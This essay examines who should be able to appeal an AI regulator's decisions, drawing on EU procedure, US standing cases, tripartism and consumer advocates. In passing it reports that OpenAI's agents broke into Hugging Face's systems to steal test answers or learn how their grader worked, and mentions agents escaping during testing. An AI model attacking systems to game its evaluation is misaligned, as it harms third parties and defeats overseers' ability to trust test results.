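Suppose a serious investigation takes five people a full year, so 40 people can run eight at once. If outsiders bring ten lawsuits a year over cases the Office declined, and each takes one official six months, the Office loses five years of staff time even if it wins every lawsuit. That is enough for one of its eight investigations.

Losing could do the Office more harm. McNeil lists fake images, sexually explicit material and cyber threats to public infrastructure among the things Brussels wants to track. If a court ordered the Office to investigate a chatbot that failed to label its images, the Office might have to take staff off the cyber threats. The judge would have read about the chatbot in detail but would know nothing about the investigation that was delayed. This is the best practical reason not to let outsiders choose a regulator's cases. It's a weaker reason to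 keep them out of court altogether, because a developer's appeal against a large fine also occupies staff, probably for longer, and nobody proposes to abolish those appeals.

Firms also need to know when a case is over. Once the Commission closes a case, the developer will sign contracts, raise money and train its next model assuming that it faces no further action. An outsider's lawsuit could upset those plans. The procedural rules set a five-year limit on fines in model cases, extendable to ten, as the draft rules for systems do, but the clock stops while the EU courts review the Commission's decision. On that wording, a lawsuit over a closing decision could leave a developer exposed to fines for more than ten years. A short deadline for outsiders to sue would remove much of this uncertainty, but the lawsuit itself may still take years.

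### What industry asked for

Industry groups made these arguments in the spring of 2026, when the European Commission consulted on its procedure for AI models. BSA (2026), which represents business software companies, stressed legal certainty, proportionality, confidentiality and due process. CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of a trade association for computer, communications and internet firms, made more detailed requests. The table compares these requests with the rules the Commission adopted in July.

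| Subject | What CCIA Europe wanted | What the Commission adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases, instead of the draft's 14 days | At least 21 days, with extensions on request |
| Hearing the complainant before closing a case | The Commission should decide on the evidence it has | A hearing, if a downstream provider's complaint started the case |
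| Reopening a closed case | Only for significant new evidence | Also for broken commitments, ineffective measures or a significant change in the risks |
| Interim measures | No such power over models, or at least a hearing first and a "direct and immediate" risk | Kept, for urgent risks of serious damage |
| Deadline for fines | Investigative steps should pause the clock | Each step restarts the clock, up to a maximum |
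| Independent experts who test models | A formal right to object to them | A right to submit reasoned observations |

Most of these requests concern a firm's ability to defend itself, and outsiders have no reason to mind if a developer gets another week to reply. But the request about complainants would have removed the only right to a hearing that the procedural rules give any outsider in a model case, even though a company that builds on the model may know something that isn't in the Commission's file.

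A second consultation, on AI systems, closed in November. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supported the safeguards for file access and the limitation periods. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended better protection for third parties who give the Commission information and equal treatment over time limits. Its summary of improvements did not include an appeal right for outsiders. The Commission could not have granted one, because who can sue it is set by the EU treaties.

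American business groups have opposed private lawsuits under privacy laws for years. In 2019 the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform argued that such lawsuits let plaintiffs' lawyers set national policy in place of expert regulators, produce conflicting rulings from one court to the next, and enrich lawyers more than victims. All three complaints could apply to AI laws, though CCIA Europe's paper doesn't discuss private lawsuits against developers.

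Opposing both appeals by outsiders and private lawsuits would leave victims with little recourse, because suing the developer is the obvious alternative to challenging the regulator. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims prove their claims. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, considers AI liability neglected, and that other members have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act.

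### Do elections and budgets correct weak enforcement?

This view relies on politics to correct a regulator that does too little. That is plausible when voters can see the harm and know whom to blame. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. Data centres are an easy issue to vote on because people can see them.

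Public attention may also have helped in Brussels. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. No court had ordered the Office to make these requests. Three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further, with fines and removal from the market if necessary.

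But these incidents made headlines around the world. If the Office overlooked a poor risk assessment that had not yet led to an accident, there might be no document to show it, and voters cannot punish a failure they never hear about. Political correction is also weak in several other situations:

- **The regulator is remote from voters.** Nobody elects the Commission. Parliament can dismiss it only as a whole, by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, and would be judging its record on everything from farming to trade. Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president and has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, but he cannot order the Office to open a case.
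- **The firms care much more than the public does.** The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Scalia's theory treats the regulated firm as a minority in need of protection, which is true in court but often not in a lobbying contest.
- **The people at risk cannot vote there.** A model that a Californian company trains can harm people in Kenya, who have no say in who becomes California's attorney general.

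Small budgets can make the problem worse. The New York Times report that Uuk summarises found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. A government that dislikes a law can weaken it by keeping the regulator small, which attracts less attention than a vote to repeal it.

Defenders can answer that some restraint is a legitimate political choice. According to the same report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners have not decided whether to regulate more strongly, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. McNeil notes that recent antitrust fines on American technology companies had already annoyed President Trump. A judge has no good way to decide whether a fine on OpenAI is worth a trade dispute, but can decide whether the AI Act covers an agent that escapes during testing, and that answer should not depend on trade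 policy.

### Replacing one pressure with another

Even if politics fails in these ways, lawsuits may not fix it. Only people with money and lawyers will sue, and they are unelected too. Scalia compared the full-time public-interest law firm to the full-time congressional lobby. Courts may also know little about who is suing. In 1971 a group called the Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee won a case that halted construction of a nuclear power plant. Scalia complained that the judgment did not make clear whether the group consisted of environmentalists, neighbours or competing coal companies.

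An AI regulator would face a similar mix. Groups worried about discrimination, copyright, children or human extinction would each want the AI Office to pursue different cases, and developers would welcome cases against their rivals. If artists' organisations had the best lawyers, the Office might spend its year on training data and neglect security. Scalia would add that judges choosing between these groups would favour the concerns of their own class.

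This is a strong argument against letting outsiders dictate which cases a regulator takes. It doesn't show that the present arrangement is neutral, since developers are no more representative of the public than outsiders are and can already go to court. It is also weaker when an outsider asks a court to correct the regulator's reading of the law. The AI Act's testing exemption means the same thing whether a rival developer, a charity or Hugging Face brings the case, and the court's ruling would bind the Office in every later case.

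## The view that people harmed or exposed should appeal

Supporters of a wider right to appeal argue that a regulator that unlawfully ignores a breach wrongs the people the law was meant to protect, just as it would wrong a developer by fining it unlawfully. If legislators require developers to secure their models so that the models can't break into other people's computers, they mean to protect organisations with computers, such as hospitals. Those who would let only developers appeal argue that a hospital loses nothing when a regulator drops a case, because it would never have received the fine, but supporters answer that the hospital loses the protection it was due under the law.

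Lawyers call people in the hospital's position *regulatory beneficiaries*, and the firms that have to obey the rule its *objects*. Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992) that courts have no good reason to treat the two differently, because both depend on the law for what they have. A factory owner who challenges a safety rule relies on property law, which lets owners decide who may enter and on what terms. A worker who wants the agency to enforce the rule relies on the safety statute. Sunstein thought judges find the owner's loss more real only because property law is older and more familiar to them. He compared this to the Supreme Court's decisions in the early twentieth century that struck down labour laws in the name of freedom of contract.

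Sunstein also disputed Scalia's claim that courts should protect minorities and leave majorities to politics. A rule that raises a firm's costs often raises prices for nearly everyone, so a firm that challenges the rule may also be defending a majority's interest. Nobody would deny it standing for that reason. Scalia had welcomed agencies quietly letting unpopular laws lapse. Sunstein replied that nobody would welcome an agency that regulated more strictly than Congress allowed, even under political pressure, and that being more lenient than the law allows is no better.

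This is a persuasive argument that beneficiaries have an interest, but it doesn't show that every beneficiary has a personal claim. Speed limits protect pedestrians, but few people think each pedestrian should be able to sue the police for patrolling too little.

### When a safety rule gives someone a right

Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a tribunal to everyone whose rights under EU law are violated. It therefore helps someone a safety rule is meant to protect only if the rule gives that person a right, and the EU's Court of Justice has found that some safety rules do and others don't.

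In 2008 the European Court of Justice sided with Dieter Janecek, who lived by a Munich ring road where dust levels broke the EU limit on far more than the 35 days a year allowed. The court held that people directly exposed to such a risk must be able to make the authorities draw up a plan to reduce it, though the plan did not have to end the breaches at once. Four years earlier, the same court had ruled against Peter Paul and other Germans who lost savings when their bank failed. EU directives required governments to supervise banks, partly to protect depositors, but the court held that the directives gave depositors no right to have the supervisor act in their interest.

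The AI Act's rules for models probably have more in common with banking supervision. Janecek could point to a numerical limit and a measuring station. A duty to assess and reduce systemic risk leaves much more to the judgment of the developer and the AI Office, and the risk has no particular location. Even a clear right would not be enough to bring a case in the EU courts, because in 2013 the Court of Justice held that Article 47 does not change the Treaty's conditions for suing, including the Plaumann test. The article could help more in a national court, against a national regulator. Lawmakers can also specify in advance who may bring a challenge, as they did in Articles 77 and 78 of the GDPR, which let people complain about the misuse of their own data and take the regulator to court.

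### The American injury test

Federal courts in the United States ask whether the plaintiff has suffered a harm. Sunstein found that no court had used the phrase "injury in fact" before 1970, when the Supreme Court adopted it as a simpler question than whether a statute protected the plaintiff. According to the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a plaintiff now has to show three things:

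- **Injury:** a concrete harm to the plaintiff personally, which has already happened or is likely to happen soon.
- **Causation:** the defendant's conduct probably caused the harm or will cause it.
- **Redress:** the order that the plaintiff wants from the court would probably prevent the harm or make up for it.

Suppose California acquires the shutdown power that Newsom has proposed and orders a developer to take a model offline. The developer easily has standing, because it loses sales, the state caused the loss and a court can cancel the order. If the state instead refuses to order a shutdown and a hospital objects, the hospital has to show that this model would probably harm it in particular, that the developer would have obeyed the order, and that some other model wouldn't have done the same damage. The Supreme Court wrote that people whom a rule directly binds "almost invariably" satisfy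 the injury and causation requirements, while outsiders usually find standing "substantially more difficult" to establish.

*Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) shows how demanding the test can be. Federal agencies have to consult the Interior Department before they fund projects that might wipe out an endangered species, and in 1986 the department decided that this duty did not apply abroad. Two members of an environmental group objected. One had seen the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, and the other had seen the habitat of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. Both intended to return but had not set a date. Scalia, by then on the Supreme Court, wrote that such plans did not make the injury imminent. Justice Anthony Kennedy suggested in a separate opinion that a plane ticket might have been enough. Scalia and three colleagues also doubted that winning the case would help the two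 women, partly because American money covered less than 10% of one of the projects.

Congress had tried to prevent this outcome by allowing "any person" to sue over a breach of the act. The Court held that this could not replace the requirement of a personal injury, because Congress would otherwise be moving the president's duty to enforce the law to the courts. Sunstein objects mainly on historical grounds. The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies" and never mentions injury, and early Congresses let people unconnected to the wrong sue for a share of the penalty. *Lujan* threatened similar rights to sue in nearly every major American environmental law.

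A reply in the same journal, *Of Citizen Suits and Citizen Sunstein*, accepts that broad grants of standing can be constitutional, but sides with Scalia against giving standing to everybody. It would let Congress authorise private citizens to sue if the statute identifies whose individual interests a violation harms. Kennedy took a similar position in *Lujan*. On this view, legislators could give standing to organisations that an AI agent has broken into, for example, but not to the public as a whole.

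The Supreme Court has since become stricter. In 2021 it considered the claims of 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists. The credit agency had sent only 1,853 of the files to businesses. The Court held that the other 6,332 people could not claim damages, although Congress had given them a right to sue, because a risk that never materialised was not a concrete enough harm.

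These limits come from the federal Constitution and don't bind state courts. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois could therefore let residents sue their states' AI regulators.

### Doctors, vape shops and fuel companies

Three recent Supreme Court cases show how outsiders fare when they want more regulation and when they want less. In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA for loosening its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug they neither prescribed nor used. They argued that looser rules would send more patients with complications to emergency rooms, where the doctors might have to treat them against their conscience or neglect other patients. The Court unanimously rejected the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that federal law already protected the doctors' consciences, and that they had not identified any doctor who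 had been forced to act against their conscience since the drug's approval in 2000.

Kavanaugh also argued that, regardless of the evidence, letting doctors sue because lax rules bring them more patients would also let them challenge a higher speed limit or weaker pollution standards, and let firefighters challenge looser building codes. The medical associations had spent money opposing the FDA, but Kavanaugh held that an organisation can't "spend its way into standing". The Supreme Court responded to the suggestion that nobody else could sue by saying that some issues are for the political process to settle.

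The next year, the Court decided *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor*. The FDA had refused to let a tobacco company sell flavoured e-cigarettes, and a retailer and a retailers' association joined the company's challenge. The FDA argued that only the company that had applied could sue. The Court disagreed, seven to two, because the tobacco statute lets "any person adversely affected" contest a refusal, and shops that could not legally stock the product were losing sales. Congress wrote that provision for refusals but not approvals, so a parent who thought an approval endangered teenagers could not have used it.

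On the same day, also by seven votes to two, the Court decided *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved California rules that made carmakers sell more electric vehicles, and fuel producers sued because they expected to sell less petrol. California replied, according to ELR's *Diamond Alternative Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), that buyers wanted electric cars anyway and carmakers would not change course if the rules were lifted. Kavanaugh, again writing for the majority, considered it common sense that lifting a rule against petrol cars would increase petrol sales. He added that a government should not be able to target an industry and then keep it out of court by calling it a bystander. E&E News' *Supreme Court green-lights suit against California waiver authority* reports that the majority declined to adopt the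 broader rule the fuel companies wanted, which would have given standing to any business that the government keeps from competing, even without proof of injury.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented in both 2025 cases. In *Diamond*, she warned that the decision would feed the perception that "moneyed interests enjoy an easier road to relief" than ordinary citizens, according to Dewey's (2025) summary for Harvard Law School. Three cases can't prove a bias, and Jackson herself had voted against the doctors, whose evidence was weak. Justice Elena Kagan, a liberal, joined the majority in *Diamond*.

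Still, both the doctors and the fuel companies relied on predictions about other people's choices. In the fuel companies' case, the Court used basic economics to support the prediction. The law firm Skadden expects businesses to need less expert evidence in future (*Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing*, 2025). Economics can usually predict which firms will lose money under strict rules, but it can't predict who will have the accidents that lax rules tend to cause. A neutrally worded test can therefore favour people who want less regulation. The new approach may also help some people who want more. Davis suggests in *Diamond in the Rough* that communities suffering from pollution could use the fuel companies' argument.

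*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the government allowed their full return only on 1 July. A company selling a product built on one of those models lost business immediately and could have made the fuel producers' argument. A hospital that thought the government restored the models too early would have been in the doctors' position.

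### Who a frontier model affects

Hugging Face suffered a real and personal injury when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, but the AI Office didn't cause it, because the Office had no enforcement powers until August. Under the American test, someone who wants a regulator to act in future must show that a future injury is likely, and a past one isn't enough. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused Adolph Lyons's request for an order against police chokeholds. Los Angeles officers had choked him during a traffic stop, but he couldn't show that they would probably do it again. OpenAI first reported that its models attacked Hugging Face to steal test answers, but according to an independent investigation that Perez quotes, they seem to have done it mainly to learn how the software that graded them worked. Other models under test may have the same reason to attack, so Hugging Face could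 make a stronger case than Lyons that it is likely to be harmed again, though a small company that an agent attacked by chance could not.

Users are in a better position to show that the harm will continue. If a chatbot leaks private conversations and the regulator lets it stay on the market, each customer faces the next leak. Millions of others may face it too, but Kennedy noted in *Lujan* that the number of victims is irrelevant as long as each one suffers a personal injury. Users also tend to act for themselves. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found that identifiable people with tangible harms usually start the complaint or lawsuit. Public-interest groups do so when the harm is diffuse or hard to attribute.

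### A one-in-a-million risk

Most people fall into that diffuse category. Suppose a regulator wrongly clears a model that exposes each of 300 million residents to a one-in-a-million risk of death every year. The expected toll is 300 deaths a year, but each resident's risk is less than a hundredth of an American's yearly risk of dying on the road. A judge who took the plaintiffs one at a time could truthfully tell each of them that the model will almost certainly not hurt them, and all 300 million would lose, including those who will die.

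An appeals court in Washington once found a way around this. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that thins the ozone layer and so causes skin cancer. The judges first dismissed the case because the risk to any one member was tiny. On rehearing they allowed it, since the group had nearly half a million members and, at a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000, two to four of them would develop skin cancer because of the exemptions. The group then lost on the merits. Over 70 years, the risk in the AI example comes to about 1 in 14,000, about 14 times greater.

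Later cases have weakened this precedent. In 2007 the same court, in an opinion by Kavanaugh, required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. In 2009 the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, refused to assume that a change in forest rules would probably harm some of the Sierra Club's 700,000 members. It required the group to name specific members who would be harmed.

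The arithmetic in *NRDC* also assumes that the deaths are separate events, which may be false for the risks that worry AI safety researchers most. The table shows three ways a model could cause 300 expected deaths a year. In all three, each resident's yearly risk is one in a million.

| How the deaths would happen | Chance that a group with 500,000 members loses at least one in a year |
|---|---|
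| Separate accidents, such as fatal medical advice | About 39% |
| A 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 3 million people | About 1 in 10,000 |
| A 1-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone | 1 in a million |

Over ten years, the group in the first row would be 99% certain to lose at least one member, so it could use the *NRDC* argument. The group in the last row has the same expected number of deaths, but it could never say that any of its members will probably die. The families of people killed in separate accidents could also sue the developer, whereas after the catastrophe there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case.

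Plaintiffs would also have to show how much of the risk came from the regulator's mistake. If proper enforcement would have removed only a tenth of the risk, the decision accounts for 30 of the 300 deaths, and the plaintiffs would need evidence for that tenth. For a frontier model, experts might disagree about the figure by a factor of a thousand.

People not yet born have the weakest position, because most courts assume that nobody can hold a right before they exist. Germany's Constitutional Court took this view in its 2021 ruling on climate policy, though it added that the state has a duty to protect future generations. The Supreme Court of the Philippines had gone further in 1993, when it let children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. The children had their own interest in the forests, so the court did not have to decide whether the unborn could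 have sued without them.

### Nobody or everybody

These examples lead to the main objection to giving standing to affected people. If courts require a likely, personal harm, they will hear a case about a leaked database and turn away one about a model that might kill millions, but if they drop the requirement, anyone can sue over anything. The Supreme Court warned of "330 million citizens" coming to court whenever they thought the government was breaking the law, and of judges constantly monitoring whether its actions were wise.

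Sunstein noticed that a plaintiff can move from one of these outcomes to the other by redescribing the harm. In 1978 Allan Bakke, whom a California medical school had rejected, did not have to prove that he would have got in without the school's racial quota. He only had to show that the school had not let him compete for all 100 places. Similarly, the plaintiffs in *Lujan* could have claimed that they had lost some of their chance of seeing a crocodile, and a resident could claim the right not to have the regulator unlawfully increase a risk. But Sunstein admitted that at some point this makes almost every citizen a victim, and suggested that courts might wait for the legislature to clearly authorize such claims.

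One reply comes from the German court's climate ruling, which held that a threat to practically everyone in the country could still affect each complainant individually. The logic is surely right. It is difficult to defend a rule that makes a danger harder to challenge as it threatens more people, except by arguing that politics deals better with widely shared dangers. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that for risks that voters can't see.

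Not everyone who could sue would. Lawsuits are expensive, and one victory over a regulator's reading of the law also helps people who didn't sue. Sunstein reports that very few people used the citizen-suit provisions in their early years. Between 1984 and 1988, plaintiffs filed just over 800 notices of intent to sue under the Clean Water Act, and the government was the defendant in 165 of the suits. Those plaintiffs could often rely on clear statutory limits, though, and the AI Act's duties on systemic risk are much vaguer. That vagueness might deter lawsuits by making them hard to win, or encourage them by allowing many people to claim a breach.

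Sunstein also proposed paying a cash bounty to citizens who win, to give each plaintiff a personal stake. This became less promising in 2000, when Scalia wrote for the Court that a bounty alone doesn't create standing, any more than a bet on the outcome would. The Court still allowed private people to sue companies that defraud the government, because the government had in effect assigned them part of its claim. A state could use that model to let people collect penalties from AI developers. It works less well against a regulator, since the government would be assigning a claim against itself.

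A more practical compromise is for legislators to name who may sue. For AI, the list might include organisations that have suffered a reported incident, operators of hospitals and power grids, and users of the AI product. These plaintiffs can show concrete losses, and a power company that sues to protect its network also protects its customers. The list would still not cover risks that no listed organisation has a reason to fight, such as a slow loss of human control over AI systems.

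Courts could instead admit everyone and limit what plaintiffs can win, for instance to a written explanation or a fresh decision. That would reduce the harm from losing control over who sues. But most plaintiffs would be the people who cared most, like the doctors, rather than those at greatest risk. A plaintiff with a one-in-a-million chance of dying would represent the other 299,999,999 people, and nobody would have checked whether they wanted that.

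## The view that groups or public bodies should appeal for the public

When almost nobody faces a large enough personal risk to be allowed to sue, a legislature can drop that requirement and let someone sue openly on behalf of the public, but it then has to decide who. Two American law professors gave different answers in the early 1970s, as environmental groups began taking government agencies to court.

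Joseph Sax of the University of Michigan thought anyone should be able to sue to protect the environment. In *Defending the Environment* (1971), he argued that officials who deal with the same companies for years start to treat every dispute as something to compromise on, while a citizen who goes to court has no such relationship to protect. He thought judges could stop a doubtful project long enough that the legislature had to consider it in public, but he didn't want them to run environmental policy. In 1970, Michigan had passed a law based on his draft. It lets any person sue a company or a state agency to protect the state's air, water and other natural resources, and a court that finds an agency's pollution standard too weak can order a better one.

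In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), Christopher Stone of the University of Southern California proposed that a group worried about a forest could ask a court to appoint it as the forest's guardian. The guardian would sue over the damage to the forest itself, and any compensation would go towards restoring it. Stone argued from existing law, in which courts appoint guardians to sue for children and companies have legal rights although they can't speak.

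Stone had in mind a pending case in which the Sierra Club, an environmental group, was trying to stop Disney from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the club's history of concern for such places did not give it standing to sue, and that it had to claim harm to members who used the valley. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, citing Stone, and would have let the valley be the plaintiff. The club then amended its complaint to mention members who hiked there, and Disney never built the resort.

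Sax's approach resembles the citizen suits in American environmental laws and the rights of environmental groups under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty. Fewer legal systems have adopted Stone's approach, but it better addresses the worry that nobody checks whether a self-appointed plaintiff represents anyone, because a judge would do so. It could also suit people not yet born, who can't hire a lawyer themselves.

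### Tripartism

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued for involving a third party for a different reason, that it makes collusion between a regulator and a firm harder. Under their proposal, *tripartism*, a public-interest group would see all the information the regulator has, join negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and be able to sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator. This goes further than a right of appeal, since the group could bring a case the regulator had dropped.

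Their argument builds on an example by the political scientist John Scholz. A regulator wants a firm to emit less sulphur, and each side can cooperate or not. The table shows the yearly cut in pollution and the firm's costs.

| | Regulator is flexible about minor breaches | Regulator enforces every rule strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
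| Firm evades the rules | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In any one year, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. If both follow these incentives, 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million, though both would have preferred 100 tons at $2 million. They can reach the better result if they deal with each other every year and the regulator stays flexible while the firm complies, becomes strict when it cheats, and forgives it when it stops.

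Long relationships and wide discretion also give the firm a chance to win the regulator over. Agencies can guard against this by rotating inspectors or tying them to a rulebook, but that also prevents useful cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite treat *capture* as a matter of degree, meaning the weight a regulator puts on the firm's interests instead of the public's.

A regulator that gives even a small weight to a firm's interests can end up letting the firm cheat. Suppose that evading a flexible regulator is worth 5 points to the firm and 0 to the public, and that strict enforcement against an evading firm leaves each with 1 point. (These are common textbook values for this kind of game.) A regulator that gives the firm's interests a weight of 10% and the public's 90% values flexibility at 0.5 and strictness at 1, so it enforces the rules. If the firm's weight is 25%, the regulator values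 flexibility at 1.25 and lets the firm cheat. The change happens at 20%, so a regulator could care almost four times as much about the public as about the firm and still not enforce the rules.

If groups can enforce the rules too, a firm that wants to cheat has to win over every group as well as the regulator, because any one of them could sue. Suppose cheating is worth €3 million and winning over each opponent costs €1 million. Cheating is profitable when the regulator is the only opponent, but not when there are also three groups. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some activists would refuse a bribe, and doubt that any company would offer one to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

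The firm could still capture the groups, and appointing a watchdog for each watchdog would never end. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a solution from economics, where a company with no competitors may keep its prices low because it fears one will appear. A group should likewise stay honest if another can take its place. For this to work, members of many groups must be able to see the deals regulators make, rival groups must be able to compete for the role, and members must be able to vote out their leaders. The state should also take the role away from a group that is undemocratic or losing support. Ayres and Braithwaite don't expect most members to pay attention. Few people read the reports of an Australian consumer federation's representatives on government committees, but enough did for members to occasionally remove a representative.

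This condition would be hard to meet in the AI cases that matter most. The AI Office's file on a security failure might show attackers how to repeat it, so the Office could share it only with a few people who had promised secrecy. Rival groups and ordinary members couldn't judge how well those people had done their job. Tripartism would work better in disputes where outsiders can check the facts themselves, such as whether a chatbot labels its images.

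### Groups that fight too much

Adding groups makes capture harder, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will sue a cooperating firm, which would give the firm less reason to cooperate. Scholz found some evidence for this worry when he compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states. Enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved, which he measured by their complaints to the safety agency. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that bad enforcement may have caused the complaints.

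Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that groups fight hard mainly because regulators exclude them. A group that can't tell whether a firm is cheating is better off assuming that it is, while a group with access to the file can tell cheating from a mistake. Leaders who can't deliver real improvements also have to offer their members dramatic confrontations instead. Ayres and Braithwaite cite studies of workplace safety committees that, contrary to Scholz's, found worker representatives were more often weak or apathetic than overzealous.

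Ayres and Braithwaite present tripartism as a theory that needs testing, not a plan ready for use. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that they take too lightly the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Evidence from existing schemes, all weaker than full tripartism, gives some support to both sides.

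### Complaints that a regulator must answer

Under section 11 of the United Kingdom's *Enterprise Act 2002*, designated consumer groups can make a *super-complaint* to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers. The CMA then has 90 days to publish what action it will take, if any, and its reasons. According to the Act's official notes, the aim is to encourage groups to complain on consumers' collective behalf. A feature can be the structure of a whole market or, according to the government's guidance *What are super-complaints?* (2015), the conduct of a single supplier.

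A minister decides which groups qualify to make super-complaints, and Parliament can reject the minister's choice. Under the *Super-complaints guidance for bodies seeking designation as super-complainants*, a group must represent consumers of some kind and meet published criteria. The government considers independence, among other things. When Consumer Scotland, a public body, applied in 2025, the consultation notice (reproduced in Business Companion's *Consultation on Consumer Scotland's super-complaint application*, 2025) cited the body's annual reports as evidence that it acts independently and impartially.

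The *Financial Services Act 2012* created a similar procedure for complaints to the Financial Conduct Authority, and the Treasury chooses which groups can use it. According to Professional Adviser's *Which? awarded 'super-complainant' status*, the first four were Which?, Citizens Advice, the Consumer Council Northern Ireland and the Federation of Small Businesses. Several groups can therefore raise the same problem, which gives the scheme a little of the competition that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

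A super-complaint does not oblige the regulator to act. In 2005 Citizens Advice complained about insurance that lenders sold with their loans, which led to a full investigation and restrictions on how lenders could sell it. When Which? complained about misleading supermarket offers in 2015, the CMA found some bad examples but decided the problem was not widespread. It still published its reasons within three months, which is more than the AI Act guarantees anyone who complains about a model.

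The same procedure could suit AI, because a regulator with 40 staff could answer a few well-prepared complaints a year much more easily than thousands of individual ones. But 90 days is a long time to wait if the complaint is that a developer's test environment is insecure.

### Official advocates for electricity customers

American states have more experience with public advocates. In most states, a commission sets electricity prices in a *rate review*, a hearing to decide how much profit a utility may earn and how to divide the costs between households and businesses. Inflation and the oil shocks of the 1970s raised prices sharply, and many voters thought the utilities had captured the commissions. In response, legislatures created publicly funded consumer advocates with an automatic right to take part in rate reviews and a right to appeal to state courts.

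Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, count 33 states with a consumer advocate's office. In 2009 a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million. Advocates receive everything the utility files and can bring their own experts. In 2006, for example, Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois commission for a price rise worth another $337 million a year, based on an 11% return on its shareholders' investment. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers, hired an expert who argued for a much lower return. The commission chose 10.045%, below even the 10.19% its own staff had recommended. A commission can reject an advocate's evidence, but it has to explain why, or a court may overturn the decision.

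Fremeth and colleagues studied all 1,349 major rate reviews in the United States between 1980 and 2007, which involved 186 utilities. They compared states with and without an advocate and followed states over time, adjusting for fuel costs, interest rates, politics and lasting differences between states. They also corrected for the fact that utilities choose when to ask for a review. They found that:

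- With an advocate, the commission allowed a return about 0.45 percentage points lower. This cost the average utility $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income, and saved a typical household about $6.
- Utilities were 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year, probably because they delayed asking for higher prices when they expected opposition.
- Prices shifted in favour of households and against business customers, which saved a typical household another $42 a year.

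The household saving is the least certain result, since it is based on only three states that created an advocate after 1990, while the estimate of lower returns is based on about 16. The general pattern is plausible, but states that create advocates may also be turning against utilities in other ways. Fremeth and colleagues tried to deal with this by using the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states would have an advocate. The estimated effect on returns rose to 0.83 points. This check isn't very convincing, because they chose ombudsmen as a sign that a state's politics favour consumers, and such politics could influence a commission directly.

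If the estimates are right, a small office with no decision-making power can change what a regulator does. However, the study can't separate the effect of the right to appeal from that of the right to take part, and it doesn't show that lowering returns was the better decision. A return that is too low can discourage a utility from maintaining its network. Much of the households' gain also came from other customers rather than the utilities, so the advocates partly served one section of the public at another's expense. In Ontario, by contrast, Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016) found that large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation before the energy regulator.

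These results may not carry over to AI for another reason. A utility that wants higher prices has to ask for a hearing, so the advocate has a case to join. Fremeth and colleagues note that advocates can also press a commission to open a review when profits look too high, but they rarely succeed because they must first prove that profits are too high. Advocates have thus had the least success in challenging a regulator's inaction, which is what an AI advocate would most need to do.

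### Why politicians create advocates

*Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) examined why some states created an advocate and others did not. It followed 46 states from 1970 to 1995, during which 31 created one, and estimated the chance that a state would do so in a given year. The chance was about 2.6% for a typical state and about 11% where Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office. A jump in oil costs like that of 1974 multiplied the chance by about two and a half, a smaller effect than that of Democratic control.

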